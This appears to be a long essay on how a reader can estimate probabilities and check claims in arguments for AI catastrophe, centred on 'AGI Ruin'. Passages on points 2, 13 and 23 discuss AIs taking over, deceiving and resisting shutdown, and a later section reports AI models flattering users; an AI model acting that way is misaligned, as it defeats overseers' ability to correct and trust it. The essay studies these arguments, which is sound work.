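Averaging reviewers' answers for each stage and then multiplying the averages can understate the chance that every stage happens. Suppose a reader finds two reviewers equally credible, and one gives 90% to each of two stages while the other gives 10% to each. Averaging and multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. But the first reviewer thought the first stage nine times as probable as the second reviewer did, so if that stage happens, the reader should weight the two reviewers 9 to 1. The second stage is then 82% likely, and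 the chance of both stages is 50% × 82%, or 41%.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* compares this to trading shares. An investor who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday will hesitate to do the same with Boeing on Thursday. They may have learned nothing about Boeing, but their losses give them some reason to trust the market price over their own judgment.

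Survival stories can be connected too. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers someone who has no idea how likely each of Cappelen and colleagues' four stories is. He argues that, because of how the stories are related, this person should expect a higher risk of destruction than the stories might first suggest. So a reader who gives each story 50% for lack of a better number shouldn't put much trust in the resulting 6.25% risk of destruction.

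### The same error in reverse

Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes people underestimate the chance that every claim in a long list is true and overestimate the chance that at least one is. Suppose there are 40 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If a reader gives each route 5% instead, she gets 87%. She would struggle to explain why any particular route deserves 5% and not 1%, but the difference takes her from thinking catastrophe unlikely to thinking it very likely. Adding the probabilities would be worse, since 40 times 5% is 200%. Adding gives the right answer only when no two routes can both happen.

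Routes can also depend on one another. If all 40 need an AI that seeks power, and the chance of anyone building one is 20%, the total chance of catastrophe from these routes can't be more than 20%.

By De Morgan's law, this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, because the reader has given each of the 40 routes too low a chance of not happening. The fallacy makes her underestimate the probability of the outcome that requires every stage. If she is unwilling to assign probabilities as high as 98%, she will underestimate the risk of catastrophe when she uses Carlsmith's premises and overestimate it when she uses Soares's requirements for survival.

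The reverse error is harder to catch because people seldom do the calculation. They just call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", which leaves the reader thinking that so many dangers must add up to a large one.

### How people judge without multiplying

Yudkowsky says he has never used the multiple-stage style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. A reader could follow this advice by judging the conclusion as a whole, but experiments suggest that people who judge without calculating also make errors, some of them in the opposite direction.

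In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second, although its chance of winning is only 0.9⁷, or 48%. A third bet paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, again putting the marble back. Most people preferred the first bet to this one, although the third has a 52% chance of winning. People's estimates for a series of draws stayed too close to the chance for a single draw, so they overestimated the chance that every draw would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be.

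People even make mistakes that can be spotted without arithmetic. "A or B" is always at least as likely as A, but Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* reports that people very often judge it less likely. The answers fitted a process like averaging, in which adding an unlikely B to a likely A lowers the estimate.

These results count against giving up multiplication. Someone who finds each of Carlsmith's six premises fairly plausible and concludes that catastrophe is fairly plausible may be making the error that Bar-Hillel found. Multiplying would rightly lower her estimate. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's criticism, which concerns the earlier step of estimating the probabilities. Silver combined his numbers correctly, but the numbers were wrong. The people choosing between bags of marbles knew the chance of each draw and made their mistake when combining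 the chances.

The way an author divides up the possibilities also affects how likely they seem. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each branch accounted for. People gave 7.8% to the last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw the same tree with three branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but this group gave it only 14%.

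In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that splitting an event into specific cases, which they called unpacking, can raise the total probability people give it. They asked students how likely it was that a person had died of natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%.

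So 40 named routes to catastrophe will probably seem more likely together than "AI causes a catastrophe somehow", even to a reader who learns nothing new from the names. A sceptic can make catastrophe seem less likely by naming many ways it could be averted. Kaufman reports that Yudkowsky still regarded Kaufman's corrected cryonics model as an unpacking trick of this sort. But unpacking can also correct a mistake. People who saw the shortened fault tree badly underestimated the missing causes, and the full tree would have helped them.

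The fault-tree result also weakens the party analogy in Cappelen and colleagues' reply to Dung, because people badly underestimated how much was missing even from a list of reasons why a car won't start.

### Uncertainty about each number

A reader may have only a rough idea of each probability. If she thinks each of six stages is between 40% and 60% likely, the product could be anything from 0.4% to 4.7%. Giving this range at least shows how little the middle figure can be trusted. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, and recommends that analysts use other ways of expressing uncertainty as well as single probabilities.

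Bates, a health economist writing as Froolow, goes further in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and argues that taking this uncertainty into account greatly lowers the estimated risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each stage of an argument based on Carlsmith's, supposing that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an AI that people can't control. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one answer at random for each stage and multiplied them. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and the headline figure was 1.6%.

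The results bunch together at the low end because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

This is correct, but it doesn't mean the reader's credence should be lower. Suppose again that one reviewer says 90% for both stages and the other says 10%. If we pick one reviewer's answer at random for each stage, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are below 10%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answer for each stage, 50% by 50%. As long as the numbers are independent, uncertainty about them spreads out the possible products without changing the average.

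The 1.6% comes from a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it for four results, you multiply their odds and take the fourth root. In the example with two reviewers, it gives 12.5% instead of 25%. Some people favour it for combining several forecasters' opinions about one event. But commenters on the essay objected that it is the wrong average for someone who doesn't know which of several risks she faces. If a coin toss decides whether she faces a risk of 1% or 49%, her chance of disaster is 25%.

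Bates's own results show the problem. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more. These alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be as low as 1.6%. The ordinary average of all the simulations is 9.65%, still well below 18.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Bates also used geometric means of odds to average the answers for each stage.

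Mixing people's answers also removes any correlation between them, because it combines an optimist's answer to one stage with a pessimist's answer to another. With the two reviewers, keeping each one's answers together raises the average from 25% to 41%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the stages are correlated.

Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the stages. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The survey can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the gap. Respondents may have conditioned too little on earlier stages when they estimated later ones, as Yudkowsky would expect. They may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out, or they may have overestimated the overall risk, as people did with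 the marbles.

Bates argues more convincingly that the spread should affect what people try to find out. A reader who thinks the risk is either 1% or 81% has much more to gain from investigating further than one who is sure it is about 25%. In the simulations, the most informative question was whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower all of humanity.

### Checks to make before trusting a total

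- Before estimating a late stage, write down the most likely explanation for all the earlier ones having come true, and estimate the stage in a world where that explanation is correct.
- Guess the total first and work out what it implies for each stage. A guess of 30% for ten stages requires an average of about 89% per stage. If that looks far too high even after conditioning, lower the guess. If it looks reasonable, the original stage estimates were probably too cautious.
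- Merge some neighbouring stages and estimate again. If the total changes a lot, don't rely on either version.
- Look for a single fact that would settle several stages or routes at once, and estimate that fact separately.
- Before reading an author's list, write down a probability for "some way that isn't on the list", because it will be harder to take that possibility seriously afterwards.

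## Choosing which points to check

Once the reader has a tree of claims and a rough probability for each one, she can decide how to spend her few hours of checking. The best points to check are ones that the conclusion depends on heavily, that she is unsure about, and that she is able to judge. If a point badly fails any one of these tests, she will learn little about the conclusion by checking it.

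### The expected change in credence per hour

Recall the point that the reader thought 90% likely to be true if catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Checking it would either raise her credence in catastrophe by 0.1 or cut it by 0.3, and she gave it a 75% chance of holding. The average size of the change she can expect is therefore:

(0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.15

Before a reader checks an argument, the probability that it will hold up, times how much her credence in catastrophe would then rise, always equals the probability that it won't, times how much her credence would then fall. If she expected the check to raise her credence on balance, she should have raised it already.

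The general formula, allowing for mistakes and for the time the check takes, is:

expected change per hour = 2 × c × (1 − c) × gap × (2r − 1) ÷ hours

Here c is her credence in catastrophe, the gap is the difference between how likely the point is to be true if catastrophe is coming and if it isn't, and r is the chance that she judges the point correctly. In the example the gap is 0.3, so a check certain to give the right answer has an expected change of 0.15. The expected change drops to 0.09 if she would be right only 80% of the time, and to zero if she would do no better than a coin toss.

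The gap also depends on how unsure she is of the point. Suppose catastrophe is impossible unless one point is true, but she is already 99% sure of it. The point is then certain to be true if catastrophe is coming and 98% likely to be true if it isn't. The gap is 0.02 and the expected change is only 0.01, even though no point could be more essential to the argument.

Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely, but rough guesses are enough to rule out bad choices. In *Finding useful questions*, Nelson (2005) discusses several measures of how useful a question is, including the absolute change used here. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CruxBench* that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Using the likelihood ratio alone would be a mistake, because it ignores how probable each answer is. The failure of the 99% point, for example, would be decisive but will almost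 certainly not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* suggests that choosing questions deliberately helps. Researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) what would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each possible outcome was and how much it would change their views. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Eight people is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose points by how much discussion they get. Even the best question scored only 6.34% of the maximum for informativeness, so any single check is likely to tell you only a little.

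Before checking a point, the reader should write down how each possible result would change her credence. The experts in that study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI first caused certain kinds of serious but limited harm. One commenter found this surprising, because such a warning might also frighten governments into acting. Someone who hasn't decided beforehand which effect is bigger can read such an event as support for whatever she already believes.

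### Targeted and random checks

The formula picks out points to target. Checking points at random instead lets a reader estimate how reliable the author is across the whole list, including the points nobody has time to check.

A random sample is a poor test of the conclusion because it can miss the points the conclusion depends on. A reader who draws eight points at random from the made-up list of 40 has a 39% chance of missing all four of those points. Targeted checks can make the author seem less reliable overall, because important, disputed points are probably harder to get right than the others. An author who gets half of them wrong may be right about most of the rest.

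A reader can check some points at random and others because the conclusion depends on them most, if she keeps the two sets of results separate. Small factual claims suit the random sample because she can look up several in an hour, which leaves most of her time for one or two of the points that matter most.

### Spot checks and minimal-trust investigations

The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand developed the *Epistemic Spot Check*, a procedure for deciding whether to trust a non-fiction book. According to LessWrong's page on the method, the reader picks a few claims from the first few pages or the first chapter and looks them up. If many are wrong, the reader can expect the same of the rest of the book. If few or none are, the author has earned some trust, especially if a claim that looked false turned out to be true. Van Nostrand uses the method to rule out obviously bad work before putting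 much time into it, and does not treat a pass as proof that a book is correct.

Her post *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019) explains why. One book claimed that nobody built ships bigger than the Romans' until the 15th century. A web search for the claim seemed to confirm it, and she and three other people believed it. At the last second she thought to look up Chinese ships, which had overtaken Roman ones about a century before European ships did, but only because she already knew how advanced China had been. A reader without the right background knowledge may not notice that a check has failed.

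Van Nostrand also checked two books on the fall of the western Roman empire, and both passed almost flawlessly. But one blames plague and climate, while the other barely discusses them and treats plague as irrelevant. The word "plague" appears 651 times in the first and six times in the second. A book can get every fact right and still leave out the better explanation. Christiano makes a similar complaint about "AGI Ruin" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He doesn't think the list engages with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. So a spot check of the list should include reading at least one good critic to see what is missing.

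Holden Karnofsky, in *Minimal-trust investigations*, describes a much deeper kind of check. The investigator picks a narrow question, stops relying on other people's judgement about it, and studies the original evidence until she can keep up with experts. Karnofsky's main example comes from his work at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The usual argument for insecticide-treated bed nets was that they are cheap and that rigorous trials had shown they prevent malaria. Karnofsky read the standard review and many of the trials themselves. The latest trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now give out. In some trials, researchers had visited homes every day or every week to make sure people were using the nets properly.

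GiveWell had to check separately whether people still used the malaria nets and whether mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide. Some of the data people offered as proof was circular, because the malaria case figures were estimates that assumed the nets worked. The case for nets held up fairly well, but Karnofsky says most such investigations left much more doubt.

These checks take a long time. Van Nostrand spent 10 to 20 hours on a thorough check of one paragraph in a published paper, and Karnofsky says 99% of what he believes still rests on some form of trust. A reader of "AGI Ruin" might manage one minimal-trust investigation, so she should save it for a point with a large gap.

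Karnofsky also recommends looking up what somebody said when a critic attacks them for saying it. For example, Christiano objects to point 13 on the grounds that researchers can study AI deception in advance. MIRI's text of point 13 already says that people could try to produce such problems early, but argues that this sounds hard because they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and produce them in the right form. The LessWrong user lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, noticed this in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point recheck, and concluded that Christiano had misread the point. This doesn't affect Christiano's separate objection that hidden problems barely change the overall chance of success. The check takes about ten minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

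### Where informed critics disagreed in 2022

Other people's checks can help a reader choose her own. The most systematic is the *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight team members gave their views on the list. They picked out these points:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | 1, 2, 8, 14, 16, 18, 23, 28, 36 |
| Most disagreement | 6, 24, 39, 42 |
| Most divided | 4, 5, 7, 9, 13, 15, 17, 21, 22, 30, 32, 33, 35, 38, 41, 43 |

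These critics agreed with some of the most alarming points on the list, such as that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (point 2). They could still have hope because they often rejected what a point seemed to imply. One of them called point 14, that some problems first appear only in fully dangerous situations, "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar problems earlier. They also agreed that an AI that single-mindedly pursues outcomes will tend to resist correction (point 23), but some thought developers could avoid building one. A reader would learn more by checking whether developers can avoid building such an AI than by verifying point 23, which these critics already accept.

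Their comments also show which points depend on others. One rater agreed that building only weak AI won't save us (point 5), "assuming #4", which is the claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Others agreed with points 8 and 9 only if point 5 holds. Anyone who reasons like this and changes their mind about point 4 has to reconsider points 5, 8 and 9, which is a good reason to check point 4 first.

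Christiano lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements. He agrees that AI will eventually far exceed human ability, that it is unlikely to stall near the human level, and that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running. Many of his disagreements are about the period before that. He expects AI to improve gradually at research, so that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up work on alignment. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they get smarter, so safety training won't have to survive one enormous jump in intelligence.

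The DeepMind team's list of the questions behind their disagreements includes two very similar ones: whether AI's abilities will increase smoothly, and whether AI will be useful for alignment research before or after it is capable of advanced deception. Both sets of critics therefore draw attention to the same claim, that there will be little or no time in which AI is strong enough to help but too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky spreads the support for this claim over several points, including 7, 12, 13 and 15, so a reader going through the list in order could easily miss how much depends on it. The critics' agreement isn't independent, though, since some of the DeepMind comments cite Christiano.

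These opinions date from 2022, and some have changed. In a later review of the survey, its organiser was somewhat more optimistic about international cooperation, and was surprised by how little language models resemble the single-minded planners that many of the arguments describe. Christiano had moved towards expecting faster change. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a gradual takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

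Agreement with a point can also go out of date. The DeepMind team mostly accepted point 8, which says that an AI that can solve the problems we want solved will readily be able to solve ones we don't want solved. By April 2026, lc thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills and those skills improved much faster than others. A commenter replied that each new generation of models still gets better at almost everything. The old ratings are therefore more useful for choosing which points to check than for deciding which are true.

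### Two checks a layperson can make

Point 1 is that human ability doesn't set a ceiling for AI. Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. A layperson can check this claim by looking at fields where performance is measured. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), by February 2026 AI was better than the best humans at a narrow range of tasks, including chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and weather forecasting. Weather forecasting is the most useful example because it isn't a game with fixed rules, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

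Point 1 also says that, by default, events won't necessarily move slowly enough for people to react easily. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that in chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everybody in only a few years. This is decent evidence against AI pausing for long at the human level, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the world would change. One of the DeepMind raters accepted point 1 but rejected any suggestion that the change would be sudden.

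The main claim of point 1 holds, and checking it takes perhaps an hour. Much of the case for catastrophe depends on it, but confirming it shouldn't move the reader much, because optimists accept it too and she was already fairly sure of it. Suppose she thought it was 98% likely to be true if catastrophe is coming and 94% likely if it isn't. Then checking it would change her probability of catastrophe by only 0.02 on average.

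Point 4 deserves more of her time. She first needs to settle what it means. Some people read it as claiming that nobody can stop AGI from being built, and others as the weaker claim that restraint by the leading developers would only delay AGI until weaker groups could build it too. The text supports the weaker reading, since Yudkowsky grants that a complete worldwide halt to progress would remove the deadline.

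There is plenty of evidence that nobody is currently holding back from building powerful AI. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI. Their companies have spent billions of dollars on it and plan to spend hundreds of billions or more. Christiano thought in 2022 that not building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious.

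But governments may be able to stop AGI development if they want to. lc argues that the resources needed to train the most advanced models have grown exponentially since 2022, and that hundreds of thousands of people must cooperate closely to make and run such models. Governments could therefore delay development by more than two years if they were serious, even if algorithms kept improving. lc cites a recent book by Yudkowsky himself and Soares as evidence. One commenter objected that point 4 doesn't rule out a delay by treaty, and that somebody in a small country would eventually be able to build AGI with whatever chips they had.

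Both can be right, because the facts about chips and supply chains count against the strong reading but not the weaker one. A process that needs a huge industry today may need much less once algorithms improve. A layperson can work this out in a few hours, but she can't find out whether governments will ever be serious enough or how long a ban would last, so her answer will still be a probability.

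The result still matters. Suppose she raises her estimate of the chance that the world stops AGI from 10% to 20%. The chance that this escape fails drops from 90% to 80%, which cuts her total risk by a ninth if she keeps her estimates for the other escapes the same. A long delay would also give researchers more time to solve alignment, so she may need to raise her estimate of their chance of success too.

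### A point she cannot settle

In point 22, Yudkowsky says that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence works, and that alignment has no such core. It should therefore be easier to train an AI whose abilities carry over to new situations than one whose good behaviour does. This would be very important if true. But lc, even after a good deal of reading and advice from people who knew the field better, wrote "Above my pay-grade" and moved on.

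Specialists didn't settle it either. One DeepMind rater mostly agreed, but thought that something like "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment. Another thought there might be a kind of system that naturally settles into being aligned. To choose between these views, a reader would need a theory of intelligence and a way to tell whether its core is simpler than any comparable core for alignment, and she can't look these up. If her verdict would be no better than a guess, r is 0.5 and the expected change is zero, however large the gap.

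Point 23 looks easier to check because it seems to predict how AI behaves. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it's off. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people switch it off without trying to get itself switched off. Anyone can test today's AI agents by changing their instructions halfway through a task, and lc reports that they accept the new instructions without resisting.

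The behaviour of present agents tells us little about the dispute. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that much of the reasoning that leads an AI to resist correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence, so present agents could be perfectly obedient and the danger would still be ahead. His critics would also expect obedience, but because they think the danger is smaller than he does. Since both views predict roughly the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. MIRI's failure to find a solution is weak evidence too because, as Christiano points out, established research fields routinely solve problems that MIRI would probably have been unable to solve.

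A reader who reaches a point like this should stop and record it as unresolved. Another ten hours of work may make her feel better informed without making her verdict any more reliable.

### AI models as checkers

An AI model can read the whole list and comment on every point in a few minutes. How useful those comments are depends on what the reader asks for.

Models are good at finding out whether something has happened. Dai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 access to a news archive and had it decide whether predicted events had occurred. People checked about 20 of its answers for each of the eight models in the study and found that 96.9% had the outcome right. A layperson needs this sort of help with point 1, where most of the work is looking up results.

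Models' probabilities have been less reliable when nobody yet knows the answer. On 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the best model's own probabilities had a Brier score of 0.195, compared with 0.116 for the market. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The important points about AI risk are more like these questions than like news reports, and no market will settle them soon.

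A model's answer can also be a guess, so the reader should measure the model's accuracy instead of relying on its tone. She can give it 20 claims from a field she knows well, including some false ones and some that nobody can settle, and count its mistakes. Its accuracy on these claims is a rough estimate of r for the formula, but probably too high for disputed points about AI, where experts disagree.

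The model may also agree with whatever she seems to believe. The evidence for this is only anecdotal. One commenter on lc's post found Claude 4.6 "pretty sycophantic" and its successor better but more argumentative. She can easily test for it by asking about the same point in two new conversations, saying in one that she finds it convincing and in the other that she doesn't. If the model's verdict changes to match her stated opinion, she should ignore it. She should also ask for the best counterexample, since Van Nostrand's search about Roman ships went wrong when she looked only for the claim itself.

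The reader might also ask a model to choose which points to check. In CruxBench, models proposed smaller questions whose answers should shift opinion about a bigger one, and Dai and colleagues measured how far market prices moved when the answers came in. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than picking moments at random. But scores had a 0.90 correlation with general ability, so stronger models should choose better.

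Models may not even be able to identify what their own conclusions depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions their forecasts would depend on. They then generated many separate forecasts and identified the questions on which the reasoning differed. The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. Before one basketball game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed on points such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read all the reports that the forecasts used, so missing information can't explain the failure.

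Most of the models tested were small ones forecasting sport and news, and a question on which a model's answers differ isn't always one that matters in the world. Still, the reader can easily copy the method that worked by asking a model for its overall verdict on "AGI Ruin" in several new conversations and comparing the reasons it gives. In the basketball tests, comparing five of the nine forecasts revealed 61% of the questions that comparing all nine did, and comparing seven revealed 83%. If the model accepts point 4 in some conversations and rejects it in others, and its estimate of the risk changes with its answer, she has found a point to check herself.

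## What the checked points say about the unchecked ones

In the made-up example, the reader checked eight points on the list and found that six hold. She can use probability theory to estimate roughly how many of the 32 points she won't check also hold.

### An estimate for the other 32 points

Suppose the author has a fixed reliability, p, which is the chance that any given point on the list is true. The reader doesn't know p, so before checking anything she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For any particular value of p, the probability that six given points hold and two given points fail is p⁶ × (1 − p)². By Bayes' rule, her new distribution over p is proportional to that expression, and scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives:

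density of p = 252 × p⁶ × (1 − p)²

This is the Beta(7,3) distribution, where 7 is one more than the number of points that held and 3 is one more than the number that failed. Its average is 7/10, so she should be 70% confident that the next point will hold. She should expect about 22 of the 32 unchecked points to hold, since 32 × 0.7 is 22.4.

The estimate is a little below the 75% she observed because eight checks are too few to outweigh the uniform prior completely. They also leave a 9% chance that the author is right less than half the time and a 5% chance that the author is right more than nine times in ten. Checking the author's other writing would reduce this uncertainty. If she had also checked ten points in an earlier essay and eight had held, she would have 14 successes in 18 checks, and her estimate would be 15/20, or 75%.

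### The chance that all of them hold

A conjunctive argument needs all of its points to hold, so an average of 0.7 isn't enough to judge it. You can calculate the chance that several unchecked points all hold either with a Beta distribution, which treats the points as sharing one unknown reliability, or by giving each point an independent probability of 0.7.

| Unchecked points that must all hold | One shared, unknown reliability | Each independently 0.7 |
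|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% |
| 32 | 0.8% | 0.001% |

The figures differ because in the first method she revises her estimate of the author's reliability after each success. If the first unchecked point held, she would have seven successes in nine and would give the next point a probability of 8/11, or 0.73. If the successes continued, she would use 9/12 for the third point and 10/13 for the fourth. Multiplying 7/10 × 8/11 × 9/12 × 10/13 gives a 29% chance that all four hold. After 31 successes in a row, she would give the 32nd point 93%. The second method keeps her estimate at 70% throughout, as if those successes were no evidence of the author's reliability.

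About four-fifths of the 0.8% comes from the 5% chance that the author's reliability is above 0.9, which would mean the eight points she checked were an unlucky sample.

Two of the points she hasn't checked are load-bearing, and with only two, it hardly matters which method she uses. The choice becomes important when somebody claims that dozens of points must all be true. A bigger worry is that the 51% was calculated as if load-bearing points were no harder to get right than the rest, when they probably are.

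### The preface paradox

Both methods give less than a 1% chance that all 32 points hold, although she thinks each is more likely true than false. This can look inconsistent, and it is a well-known puzzle in philosophy.

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admits that this may be unwelcome, since the author would have to change some belief to have a rational set.

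The puzzle mostly goes away if the author has credences instead of plain beliefs. Someone can be 99% sure of each of 300 independent statements and only 5% sure that they are all true, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In the same way, Yudkowsky can admit in point 41 that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken and still be very confident in each of the other points.

The reader can therefore mark every unchecked point "probably true" without contradicting herself. But she would be wrong to treat the marked points as settled and reason from several of them together, because four points that each deserve the mark have only a 29% chance of all being true.

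### Trusting a source before checking its claims

It may be reasonable for her to raise her credence in a claim about molecular machines because the same author was right about Go, even if doing so seems wrong. A result in mathematical logic suggests that an ideal reasoner with limited time would sometimes make this kind of inference.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who gives probabilities to mathematical statements long before anybody has proved them. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares in each statement at a price set by its probability. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.5 means a price of 50 cents. The paper calls the reasoner a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

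*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that if a fast procedure produces only provable statements, a logical inductor learns to trust it, even if the proofs take longer and longer to find. The probability it gives to the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. These probabilities act as prices for bets that pay a dollar if the statement is proved. If the price stayed at 80 cents, a trader could keep buying each new statement, collect a dollar when the proof arrived, and profit without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016), compares this to following a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures were hard to prove but kept turning out to be true. A logical inductor would give his next conjecture a high probability well before it could check it.

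The made-up list's author has a much worse record than that, so a related result fits this case better. When a logical inductor can find no pattern that predicts which statements are true, the probability it assigns to each one approaches the fraction that are true. For instance, it assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. If the reader can't tell in advance which of the author's points will fail, she should likewise give each point a probability close to the author's success rate.

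These theorems describe the long run, so they don't show that eight checks are enough. They also assume that proofs keep arriving. Some of the points about AI may not be settled until it is too late to use the answer, and an author can't build a track record on those points.

### When the estimate fails

The figure of 22 depends on the eight checked points being typical of the rest, which they won't be if she picked the easy ones. An author can look up when AlphaZero surpassed human players as easily as a reader can, so getting such facts right is weak evidence that the author is also right that alignment has no simple core.

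Points from different fields cause a similar problem. Suppose five of the eight points she checked were facts about history and technology, and all five held. The other three were technical claims about how training shapes an AI's goals, and only one held. Using the same formula for each group gives 6/7, or 0.86, for the factual points and 2/5, or 0.4, for the technical ones. If 24 of the unchecked points are technical and eight are factual, she should expect about 16 of them to hold. Three checks are a poor basis for the 0.4, but they concern the kind of point that makes up most of the list. In "AGI Ruin", 27 of the 43 points are technical, so someone who checked only the nine strategic points would have little idea how reliable the technical ones are.

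The worst case is that many of the points depend on a single assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 70% chance of being right, and 20 of the 32 unchecked points are true if it is right and false if it is wrong. Each of the other 12 independently has a 70% chance of being true. She should still expect about 22 true points on average, but the actual number is very unlikely to be 22. It will be about 28 if the assumption is right and only about eight if it is wrong.

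Checking points one at a time can easily miss this, because the checker may share the assumption. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suspects that something similar has happened with AI. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere recalls that many of the early arguments imagined an idealised planning program, quite unlike the systems companies now train on large amounts of data. Sempere isn't sure which of the old worries, such as that an AI would want to dominate the world, still apply. A commenter answered that modern training makes catastrophe more likely, because it gives developers few ways to control what goes on inside an AI. So even if the old assumption is wrong, the risk isn't necessarily lower. The reader should recheck whether each point that relied on the assumption holds without it.

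### Evidence that somebody has selected

A list can mislead even if every point on it is true, because its author chose which points to include.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the right credence could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided what to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

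| The speaker's rule | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three tosses in advance and report how they landed | 89% |
| Report three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. Under the second, the speaker can find three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it doesn't, so the ratio is only about 1.4. Under the third, the speaker's silence about the other seven tosses means they were all tails.

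An author who sets out to list the arguments for catastrophe is most like the speaker with the second rule. Finding 40 respectable arguments is some evidence of danger, but the author could perhaps have found nearly as many if the danger were small. One commenter on the essay suggested a useful test, which is to compare the real case with the best one a skilled advocate could make if the evidence were evenly balanced. If the real case is about that good, the reader should keep her original estimate of the danger. She should raise it only if the real case is better, and lower it only if the real case is worse.

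In *The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, Yudkowsky contrasts a "clever arguer", who writes down the conclusion before looking for reasons, with a curious inquirer, who collects all the signs before writing down a probability. The inquirer's probability is evidence because it would have been different if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion shows only who paid for it. An author can inquire honestly for years and then write a one-sided list to persuade other people. In that case, the author's overall probability is better evidence than the length of the list.

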